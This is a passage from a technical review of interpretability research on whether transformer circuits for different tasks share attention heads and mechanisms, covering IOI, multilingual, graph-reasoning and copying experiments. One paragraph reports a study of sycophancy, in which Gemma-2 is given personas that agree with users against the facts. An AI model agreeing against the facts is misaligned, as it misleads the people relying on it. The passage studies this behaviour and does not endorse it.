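The 17–25% figures exaggerate the contrast, because at least half of the components in the new circuits are MLP blocks, and the researchers had traced only attention heads in the original two. Counting only heads, the Colored Objects circuit shares four of the nine heads in the Greater-Than circuit and four of the seven in the capitals circuit. The IOI circuit shares 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit, so the original pair still overlaps clearly more.

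The capitals task also shows that shared heads can do "the same job" in only a loose sense. The four heads its circuit shares with the other two are all mover heads. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is", these heads attend to "France" but raise the score of "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. They can do this because early MLP blocks have already added information about the country at that position. The heads still move information from the position they attend to, but they don't simply copy the word there.

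The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects was much lower in larger models. In a preliminary search for heads that directly affect the answer, the two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten heads that mattered most for IOI in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads on both tasks and one as a negative mover head on both. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more possible paths, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads. The 78% figure therefore depends on the model as well as the two tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) is similarly cautious about this work, accepting that reuse can happen but warning against assuming it in a new setting.

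### One task in two languages

Translating a task changes nearly every word but can leave its structure intact. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the multilingual model BLOOM-560M on IOI sentences in English and Chinese. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

For each head, the researchers counted how many of 50 prompts it made a large contribution to the residual stream on. The counts for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. Some of that correlation could come from heads that are active on almost any text, so the researchers added a control task in English, completing sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". The counts for English IOI and this task had a correlation of 0.48.

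Changing the language therefore altered the pattern of active heads less than changing the task did. But much of the similarity is probably generic, like much of the overlap Li and Subramani measured. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of the heads English IOI shared with the control task were also active in Chinese IOI. The comparison also relies on only one control task, which is a weak baseline.

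They then ran path patching separately in each language and found largely the same heads. Based on tests of attention and copying, they assigned these heads the same roles as in the original IOI circuit. The path patching is causal evidence that the heads matter in both languages, but the evidence that they play the same roles is mostly observational. "Same" here means that both circuits find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. A more direct test would put a head's activation from an English prompt into the run on the matching Chinese prompt and check whether the later heads respond as usual.

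The researchers found heads with the same main roles in two separately trained models, GPT-2 small and a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. The match was between types of head, not between heads at the same positions. It was also incomplete, since GPT-2 had negative name movers, while the Chinese model had a head that lowers the repeated name's score using information directly from the duplicate-token heads.

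The past-tense task requires different steps in the two languages, because Chinese verbs don't change form for tense. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, Zhang and colleagues found three heads that promote the verb in both languages. Disabling them lowered past-tense verbs in the model's ranking by an average of 142 places in English, and lowered verbs by 202 places in Chinese. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms and were often active in English but not in Chinese. Without the last few MLP blocks, the share of prompts on which the model's top answer was the right verb fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. The two languages thus share the step that retrieves the verb but not the step that inflects it, which a single overlap score for the whole circuit would not show.

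Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a similar pattern across 29 languages and five model families. They patched each attention head to measure its effect on verb agreement, then compared the maps of important heads between languages. Two languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar maps than a pair in which only one language's verbs do. English allowed a check within one language, because its regular present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). Its map became more similar to those of the inflecting languages in exactly those cases, although the form of the prompt stayed the same.

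Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages had very similar attention profiles, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But each profile has only three numbers, the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else. Important heads in inflecting languages gave about 69% of their attention to "everything else", so heads with quite different jobs could look alike on this measure.

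### Sharing among closely related tasks

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Four heads were important for all three tasks. One attends between neighbouring members of a sequence, for example, and another attends to the latest member and promotes the next one. Removing any of the four from the combined circuit lowered performance by at least 27% on every task, which is causal evidence that all three tasks need these heads. The evidence that the heads do the same thing on each task comes mainly from their attention patterns and outputs.

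In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied tasks whose relations to one another are known exactly. They trained a small transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Given A B C, for example, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C, "reverse" returns C B A, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. Each node is a single unit in the output of an attention or MLP module, much smaller than a whole head. For each operation, the researchers trained a mask to keep as few units as possible while preserving the model's output, and replaced the other units with their average values.

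Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard similarity between 0.20 and 0.30. "Reverse" and "swap" reached 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for two random circuits of their size. The researchers also ran each circuit on the other operations to test transfer.

| Circuit A | Circuit B | Jaccard | Accuracy of A on B's task | Accuracy of B on A's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
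| echo | copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| swap | copy | 0.37 | 65% | 16% |
| swap | reverse | 0.42 | 27% | 1% |
| swap | shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |

The "repeat" circuit could also do the "copy" task, but not vice versa. This makes sense if repeating uses the copying mechanism plus something that starts a second pass. The "swap" and "reverse" circuits shared more units than the "repeat" and "copy" circuits did, but transferred much less well to each other's tasks.

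Mondorf and colleagues describe the "copy" circuit as largely embedded in the others. Their overlap scores only partly support this, since the other circuits contain between 42% and 57% of its units. The "repeat" circuit contains the fewest, at 42%, but copies best, with 90% accuracy, so the model may have more than one set of units that is sufficient for copying.

The researchers also combined circuits by keeping every unit that appeared in either one. On "echo", the "repeat" circuit scored 6% and the "reverse" circuit scored 0%, but their union scored 78%. On "reverse", the union scored only 10%, compared with 96% for the "reverse" circuit. Mondorf and colleagues take the new ability as a sign of some modularity. Their tentative explanation is that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a task the full model can already do. But the union also has more units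 than either circuit, and adding the same number of random units to one circuit would show how much of the gain comes from size.

All of this causal evidence is about outputs, not the intermediate values that the shared units carry. The overlap also depended heavily on how the researchers ablated the remaining units. When they replaced those units' values with zeros instead of averages, the two circuits for the same operation had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.19 to 0.54.

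### What the shared heads receive

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of the heads it studied, and that those heads produced the same outputs for both styles. When different tasks reused a head, however, its outputs often differed. A shared head can also receive different inputs, such as the language-specific signals that Franco and colleagues found in multilingual IOI. Mohapatra and Bassett found in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) that changing the task while keeping the facts in the prompt fixed altered how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the model.

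## Can the same heads compute different things?

A head has the same QK and OV matrices on every prompt, so if it does different things on two tasks, the cause must be its input or how later components use its output. Earlier components may write different vectors into the residual stream, which changes where the head attends and what it copies. The head may also respond to many directions in the residual stream, only some of which matter on a given task. Later components may process the same output differently, much as the effect of x₁ on the AND/OR unit depends on c.

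### Many channels in one head

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK matrix it gives

QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. Each σ is a non-negative number that gives the strength of its piece. The head's score for a destination d and a source s then becomes

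score(d, s) = Σₖ (x(d) · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x(s))

Each term acts as a separate channel that multiplies the amount of uₖ at the destination by the amount of vₖ at the source. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.

A head might have two channels, both of strength 1. On one task, earlier components write 3 units of u₁ at the destination and 2 units of v₁ at the correct name, so the name scores 6. On another task, they write 3 units of u₂ and 2 units of v₂ at those positions, and the name scores 6 again. The attention pattern is the same and the edges may be too, but a different channel produces the score. A channel also multiplies the amounts at the destination and the source, so if the destination amount changes from 3 to −3 while the source stays the same, the channel reduces attention to a token instead of increasing it.

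Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether these channels correspond to meaningful features, using small models where they could observe the features directly. One model stored 100 features in 50 dimensions, and they trained its single head to attend when two tokens contained one of 20 chosen pairs of features. After training, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, so one head recognised 20 unrelated pairs through separate channels. They also proved that when a head has only one pair to recognise, the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Correlations between features can pull the vectors out of alignment. In real language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true features in advance.

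In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions inside the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to keep as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's output. On IOI, the masked model kept about 9% of the directions and gave the same answer as the full model roughly 77% of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined one name mover, head 6 of layer 9 (counting from zero), and described three of its directions. One has a very high value at the first token and almost none elsewhere. Another separates names from actions, averaging +3.5 on words like "Mary" and −4.4 on words like "gave". A third is high on names, often more so at the first mention than at later ones. These descriptions come from activations, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. All three directions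 are active on the same task, so they show that a head has several parts but not that its function changes between tasks.

When researchers study heads on a wider range of text, they find that the same head can do different things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Previous work had found a head in an early layer that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the pieces of a long word that the tokenizer has split, and between the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its activations fall into three distinct clusters, one for each behaviour. A circuit for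 breaking lines and a circuit for reading dates could therefore both include this head, even though it performs a different step in each.

Training doesn't necessarily push a model to give each function its own head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent processes. The models represented these processes in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, but the attention heads did not have to specialize by process, because the task constrains only their combined contribution.

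### Tracing what makes a head attend

To find out whether a head attends for the same reason on two prompts, a researcher has to know which channels carried the attention and which components wrote to them. Franco and colleagues built ACC++ (ACC stands for "attention-causal communication") for this purpose.

1. Choose a head, and a destination and source token between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual-stream vector at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components.
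3. Project each of those outputs onto each of the head's u vectors. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, about 118 earlier components and 64 channels give roughly 7,500 candidates.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the same averaging of slopes that EAP-IG uses.
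5. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and recompute the attention weight after each removal. Stop when it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

A second search uses the v vectors to find the signals on the source side, removing each candidate from every available source token at once. Both searches measure the attention weight after the softmax, because a contribution that raises every token's score equally does not change attention.

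The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is a constant. Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5 for English IOI. With 15 tokens available, evenly spread attention would give each token a weight of 0.067, and the search stops when the chosen token's weight falls below 0.167. They picked k by looking at how attention weights are distributed, without a principled rule. A lower k gives a larger circuit.

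ACC++ builds a whole circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the answer, finding the signals into each head, moving to the components that wrote those signals, and repeating. This takes one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, so ACC++ can pick up information that would be the same in a clean and a corrupted run, which activation patching misses. In GPT-2 small, an IOI circuit for a single prompt has 154 edges on average.

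ACC++ tests what causes attention, which isn't quite the same as what causes the answer. As a check, Franco and colleagues intervened on some of the signals, and IOI performance changed more than when they intervened on random ones. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

### One name mover and two name orders

Franco and colleagues ran ACC++ on 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings. In half of them, the answer is the first name, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other half, it is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They kept the prompts the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard similarity, counting two edges as the same only if they also used the same channel.

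The circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly into answer-first and answer-second groups, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, circuits grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither factor separated them cleanly. The groups were generally harder to see when the researchers compared only edges, and harder still when they compared only nodes. So an ordinary overlap score can miss differences that comparing signals reveals.

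They next took the most typical circuit from each group in GPT-2 small, added up the signals entering each head, and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Head 9 of layer 5, written (5,9), received almost the same signals in both circuits. For the name mover (9,9), the destination signals had a negative similarity, although both arrive at the same word, the final "to". Its source signals had a similarity near zero.

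To the extent that the destination signals point in opposite directions, they make the head attend to opposite kinds of token. But (9,9) attends to the correct name in both circuits, so the source signal from that name must also differ between them. The low similarity on the source side is consistent with this.

In the answer-second prompt, four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues call "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8,6), which attends to "Jack", writes the matching feature at the final "to", and the match makes head (9,9) attend to "Kelly". In ordinary text, the "second item" feature is also strong at places like the "2" of "IRS-1 and IRS-2", or where code sets y after x. It appears to represent being second in general, rather than anything specific to names.

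This can't work when the answer comes first. In the answer-first prompt, the signals that lead (9,9) to "Justin" have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In both circuits, though, the same five MLP blocks mark the answer as a proper noun, and (9,9) uses that mark.

The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. In the automated procedure, one language model summarises what the 40 passages where a signal is strongest have in common. Another then judges whether the summary fits 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. In GPT-2 small, the median accuracy was 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and 63% of the signals passed a test of statistical significance, compared with only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. For the two circuits above, Franco and colleagues used a stronger model to write the descriptions but did not run it through the full scoring procedure, and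 they call all such interpretations suggestive.

The cosine similarities don't depend on the descriptions, so the finding that (9,9) receives different signals is better supported, although it comes from one typical prompt per name order. A stronger test of the verbal account would add the "second item" signals from an answer-second prompt to an answer-first one. If the account is right, (9,9) should shift its attention towards the second name, which is the wrong answer in that prompt.

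### Four languages

The bilingual IOI study found that BLOOM uses largely the same heads in English and Chinese. Franco and colleagues asked whether shared heads also receive the same signals. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with the same name orders and sentence patterns in each language, and traced them in the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the heads and MLP blocks that were active in one language were active in all four.

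When the researchers included the channels in the comparison, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for prompts with the same name order in different languages were generally more alike than those for prompts in the same language with different name orders. Some signals therefore seem to be shared by all four languages and others specific to one. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

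The differences were also larger between less similar languages. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with how much their syntax differs and at 0.88 with how distantly they are related. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages make only six pairs, three containing English and three between Romance languages, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between English and the Romance languages. The circuit distance also counts differences in both edges and channels, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the signals differ.

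### The same facts under different instructions

IOI prompts in two orders or two languages contain different text, so their signals must differ somewhat. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the information in the prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt specifies whether the edges A→B, B→C and A→C are present in a graph with nodes A, B and C. One task is to determine whether A→B and B→C are both present, which would make a path from A to C. Another is to determine whether the direct edge A→C is present. These two tasks have opposite answers on half of the possible graphs.

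One study tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, it measured influence among three attention heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. It did this by shifting a head's output a fixed amount in each direction and recording how far the activations at the later sites moved. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from one about the path to one about the direct edge more than doubled the influence of H1 on H3, from 0.011 to 0.024 standard deviations in H3 per standard deviation in H1. The influence of H1 on H2 went from −0.015 to almost zero. Influence patterns also changed in the other four models.

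These influences are small, and they include effects through every component in between. They show that the same change to a head affects different tasks differently, but not which steps differ.

#### Changing the task inside the model

In a second, clearer experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B two simpler tasks. The model had to say whether the edge in Fact 1 is present in one task, and whether the edge in Fact 2 is present in the other. The two prompts differ by a single digit. They measured the average difference this digit makes to the activations before layer 12, across reference prompts where both questions have the same answer. They then added that difference while the model processed a new prompt with the Fact 1 question, or subtracted it for a prompt with the Fact 2 question, leaving the written instruction unchanged.

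After the edit, both models switched to the answer for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two facts lead to opposite answers, and kept giving the right answer on all 512 prompts where the answers agree. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. The edit therefore changed which fact determined the answer, rather than just pushing the models towards "true" or "false".

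The heads changed with it. The researchers measured how much a head's output changed when they switched one fact between present and absent. The table gives the mean squared change for prompts that ask about Fact 1.

| Model and head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
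| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The response to Fact 2, as a share of the response to all three facts, rose by 78.9 percentage points in Gemma's H2 and 97.1 in its H3. In Qwen, it rose by 68.7 points in H2 and 91.8 in H3. Mohapatra and Bassett looked at every head in both models and found that most heads in the later layers, not just H2 and H3, had shifted towards the other fact.

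H2 and H3 each contribute very little to selecting the fact, even though their responses follow the task closely. With the edit still in place, the researchers restored one head at a time to its output from the unedited run. This undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the margin between the two answers. Either the model spreads the selection over many components, or other components make up for the restored head.

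#### Predicting one head from another

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the link between H2 and H3 depends on the task. For each prompt, they shifted H2 in two directions, recorded the changes in H3, and built a linear map from the shifts to the changes. They made one map with the edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt that differed in one fact, and used the maps to predict how H3 would change.

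In Gemma, the map for the matching condition had a 53.6% lower mean squared error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, its error was only 5.0% lower. Compared with a baseline that predicts no change in H3, the matching map had 18% of the error in Gemma and the averaged map had 40%. In Qwen they had 81% and 85%, so neither map predicted much. The Gemma results are therefore fairly good evidence that H3 reads H2 differently on the two tasks, while the Qwen results provide little. The researchers had to measure a new map for every prompt, so it isn't clear that the maps would work on other prompts.

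A related experiment also kept the task fixed. Versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph problems had to determine whether two edges were both present. The researchers changed H2 in the way that normally accompanies adding the first edge, and they made the same change with and without the second edge. H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the second edge was present, which is when the first edge affects the answer. In Gemma, the increase came from only one of the two edges they targeted. For the other, the effect was slightly reversed after they subtracted the effects of random changes.

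Later components react differently to the same output here, but this doesn't show that the algorithm changed. A single fixed algorithm can respond differently to the same input depending on context. For example, any procedure that computes AND responds to its first input only when the second is 1.

### One algorithm with a different argument?

The same objection applies to the experiment with the two facts. A programmer would write one program, "read fact n", and run it with n = 1 or n = 2, rather than write a separate program for each fact. On this view, the edit changed the value of n, and the heads ran the same program as before.

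The data fit this description well. The edit almost swaps the responses to the two facts, and the average margin in favour of the instructed answer went from +8.99 to −8.97 in Gemma and from +24.10 to −24.13 in Qwen. The same edit worked whichever edges were present, as it should if the model stores n separately from the facts. Two unrelated routines could also produce this swap, but only by coincidence. The description can be tested further, because it implies that an edit built the same way for Fact 3 should make the heads respond to Fact 3.

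However, the matching map was much better in Gemma, which doesn't fit one simple version of "read fact n". In that version, H2 uses n to select the right fact and passes on its value in a standard format. H3 could then treat H2's output the same way whatever n was, and one map would serve both tasks. Perhaps H2 instead carries the two facts in different directions, and n also affects which of them H3 responds to. The two tasks would still share an algorithm at the level of "read fact n", but some of the steps between heads would depend on n.

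The objection gets weaker as the tasks become less alike. Checking for a path means combining two facts, while checking for a direct edge means looking up one. If we describe both as "answer the question about the graph", with the question as the argument, then we could say that any two tasks share an algorithm, because a language model always "follows the instruction", with the instruction as the argument. We can't use a description that broad to predict what happens inside the network. A claim that two tasks share an algorithm is informative only if it specifies which internal value the argument changes and which later steps stay the same, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

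#### Does the head itself treat the cases alike?

Luger and colleagues faced this problem with another head in Claude Haiku 3.5. On multiple-choice questions, the head attends from the point where the model is about to answer to the correct option, and copies that option's label. It does something similar on other text, for instance when the model classifies the sentiment of a passage or follows a dialogue between two speakers. The features involved are entirely different in each case. The head might have one function, "find the content marked as relevant and copy it", or many functions that happen to follow the same pattern.

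Luger and colleagues used the answer-selecting head's weights to test whether it applies a single function to different inputs. They passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up close to it. The closest were other features that mark relevant content, although these were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The head maps different inputs to nearly the same internal value, as one would expect of a single function that takes different arguments. When they did the same with the line-width head and a feature for years, the closest features were all about years, which supports the view that reading years is a separate function. They lean towards a single function for the answer-selecting head but aren't fully convinced, since they checked only a handful of examples and have no precise description of what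 the head does.

Head (9,9) in GPT-2 small seems different from the answer-selecting head because its weights respond to the difference between the two name orders. ACC++ signals contain only directions that the head's QK matrix responds to, and these signals differ between the two orders. But the head copies the attended name in both cases, and Franco and colleagues describe its high-level role as the same.

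Different internal states don't always mean different steps, either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user against the facts. They gave Gemma-2 personas that agree out of warmth, to flatter, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the persona from the activations with perfect accuracy. The abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry", but in the detailed results the three personas mostly use the same heads, and only the warm one has specialised heads. Removing the main directions that characterise each persona changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%. The model clearly represents which persona it is using, but this representation may have little effect on how it comes to agree.

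#### How the level of description changes the verdict

Even the AND/OR unit runs a single algorithm if we count c as an input, because it always adds three numbers and compares the sum with 1.5. The larger cases can also be described as running either one algorithm or more than one.

| Comparison | Level at which the computation is the same | Level at which it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Fact 1 or Fact 2 | Report the state of fact n | Which fact the heads respond to, and in Gemma how H3 reads H2 |
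| IOI with the answer first or second | Attend to the name that isn't repeated and copy it | Which property of the name attracts (9,9) |
| IOI in four languages | Attend to the name that isn't repeated and copy it | Which channels carry some of the information |
| Checking for a path or a direct edge | Answer a question about the listed edges | Whether the model combines two facts or looks up one |

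The coarse description is accurate in every row, but it omits details that matter for some purposes. "It copies the name" is enough to describe what (9,9) writes once it has attended to a name, in either name order. Interfering with the circuit requires the finer description. If Franco and colleagues are right about the signals, removing the signal for "second item in a parallel pair" should disrupt (9,9) when the answer comes second but have little effect when the answer comes first, even though the same head writes the answer in both cases.

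## Can circuits with little overlap compute the same thing?

Shared heads can do different work, but this doesn't show that circuits with few shared edges can do the same work. Testing that requires different circuits for the same task and a way to tell whether their differences change the computation.

### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model had to produce the target next, like completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia family of models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands according to their frequency.

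They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, so no band was too hard for them. Pythia-70M did so only 30% to 67% of the time, which makes its results less reliable.

| Model | Edge Jaccard, same band | Edge Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy gain on own condition | Accuracy gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
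|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands have an average similarity of 0.37, but two circuits for the same band score only 0.39, so the low similarity between bands does not by itself show that they use separate mechanisms. The band does affect which edges ACDC selects, since the gap between same-band and different-band similarity is statistically reliable in all five models. This gap amounts to between 8 and 55 edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges.

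In the four larger models, copying circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words, and they worked better on common words than the common-word circuits did on rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. This asymmetry probably reflects the size of the copying circuits rather than a general need for extra components to process rare words. When the researchers repeated the experiment with verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

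### Do the extra edges belong to one band?

If rare words had their own mechanism, adding the edges found for rare words should raise accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

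transfer efficiency = average gain on the other four conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the added edges raise accuracy equally on every condition, and a value near 0 means they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone has an accuracy of about 0.12. The added edges raise accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so the transfer efficiency is 0.733 / 0.756, or 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 0.010.

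Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found for only one condition, but they seem to have used a broader set. In all five models, adding these edges to the core raises accuracy on their own condition to that of the full circuit. The added edges may therefore be all those outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, transfer efficiency mostly measures how well a complete circuit for one band works on another. High transfer would still be good evidence against separate mechanisms, but it wouldn't show that edges unique to rare words also help with common ones.

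The added edges helped their own condition slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage vanished when the researchers replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of corrupted activations, but the three largest models then performed near chance, which left little room for an advantage. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, although transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large difference between bands than against a small one. In the verb-agreement experiment, which included fewer checks, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%.

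The circuits also share the heads that do the copying. Models usually copy a sequence with previous-token heads, which record what came before each word, and induction heads, which use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word after it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer are in the core. Edges found for only one condition more often involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Only about 1% of those edges turned up in all three searches.

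These supporting connections matter, since the core alone performs poorly in Pythia-1.4B, but many different selections of them work. The circuits therefore shared a mechanism despite their low overlap score. The experiment doesn't show two separate sets of heads copying in the same way.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this kind of variation. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head a to head b, but not the edge from a to head c. In an edge-level evaluation, b receives a's normal output, and c receives a corrupted version. In a source-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit, so c receives a's normal output too.

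Makou and colleagues found that the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when evaluated at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference grew from 0.22 in Pythia-70M to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, where the core looked almost complete at source level even though it could barely copy at edge level.

Source-level evaluation is especially unhelpful for comparing circuits because two circuits with the same sending components always get the same score on the same prompts, no matter how they connect those components. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use it.

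### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

High transfer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the method can't detect two mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule to use. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a query token and answers with the token after it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and looks up the query token in a table it memorised during training.

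Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not recall of the memorised table, while removing the MLP blocks from those layers damaged recall but not copying. So the researchers knew before searching for circuits that these models used two routes.

The average edge similarity was 0.789 between circuits from repeated searches for the same route and 0.211 between circuits for different routes, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When a circuit for one route was tested on the other, it chose the right answer over the wrong rule's answer only 57.7% of the time. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the edges specific to one route did not help with the other.

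The method can therefore distinguish copying by attention heads from a table stored in MLP blocks. Two ways of copying that both use attention heads would be harder to tell apart, and this control doesn't test that case.

### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find circuits for the same task with as little overlap as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and gave each edge a trainable score. The training objective rewards a circuit for getting the right answers, for using few edges, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding a circuit R, they searched again with an extra penalty:

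overlap penalty = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is an edge's trainable score, and σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the search less likely to reuse an edge of R but doesn't prevent it. The researchers set all edges outside a circuit to zero and call the circuit a "sheaf" if it still works.

For IOI, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, a similarity of 0.019. Both circuits ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt. On benchmarks of grammar and code documentation, the similarity was between 0.051 and 0.110, and every circuit was at least 91.3% accurate. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits with similarities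 between 0.185 and 0.264.

The two IOI circuits overlap much less than the circuits for copying and for the memorised table do, even though the latter two follow different rules. The models and search methods differ, but it seems unlikely that any fixed cutoff on edge similarity could tell us whether two circuits use the same mechanism.

However, the circuits have more in common than the score of 0.041 indicates. Their node similarity is 0.64, because each contains over two thirds of the model's components. They mostly connect the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways.

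The 96 shared edges could also account for much of the circuits' accuracy. Chen and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits and were left with 11 edges that were over 90% accurate on their own. Removing three of these edges lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded all three found no circuit above 80%. The search did find good circuits for each name order separately, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small differ by name order.

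#### A three-edge circuit that probably counts names

Those three edges alone also form a circuit, with 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. The edge into the head determines only what the head copies, not where it attends. With every other input set to zero, the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt.

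Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. Because one name occurs twice, the head probably lowers that name's score about twice as much as the other name's. The correct name then gets the higher score without any step that detects the repetition or directs a later head away from the repeated name.

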